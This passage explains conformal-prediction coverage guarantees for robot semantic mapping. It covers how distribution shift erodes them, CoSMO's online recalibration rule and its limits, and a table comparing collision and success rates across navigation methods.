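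The guarantee assumes that test environments come from the same distribution as the calibration environments. Sundarsingh and colleagues broke this assumption by changing the number and positions of the trees and simulating dusk and dawn. With a 90% target, the share of correct maps fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, and mission success fell from 96.7% to 93.4%. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light. Missions still succeeded more often than the target, but the guarantee no longer applied.

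Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, address such shifts by recalibrating while the robot moves. A larger model or a person supplies the true labels after a delay, and the robot updates its permitted miss rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if a label set missed a true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which enlarges later label sets. The long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ even if the data are not exchangeable, but slowly. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, the theorem takes 9,100 steps to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. That average is calculated from the delayed labels, and coverage at the moment of planning can differ if scenes change during the delay. The average can also hide poor coverage in particular rooms.

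Wang and colleagues tested CoSMO in 2,195 simulated indoor episodes. A semantic collision means that the robot came too close to an object, given the object's type.

| Method | Reached all targets | Semantic collision |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle positions only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Same margin around every obstacle | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| CoSMO | 13.8% | 9.8% |

CoSMO's headline 61.6% reduction in collisions is relative to a robot that ignores object types. Compared with using the most likely label, CoSMO reduced collisions by 25% but also reached its targets less often. On a real four-legged robot, the most likely label was right 58% of the time, while CoSMO's label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, close to the intended 90%.

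CoSMO's coverage guarantee applies only after the relevant labels are in its dictionary, which starts empty. If no known label fits a new kind of object, the robot avoids physical contact with it but adds no further safety margin.
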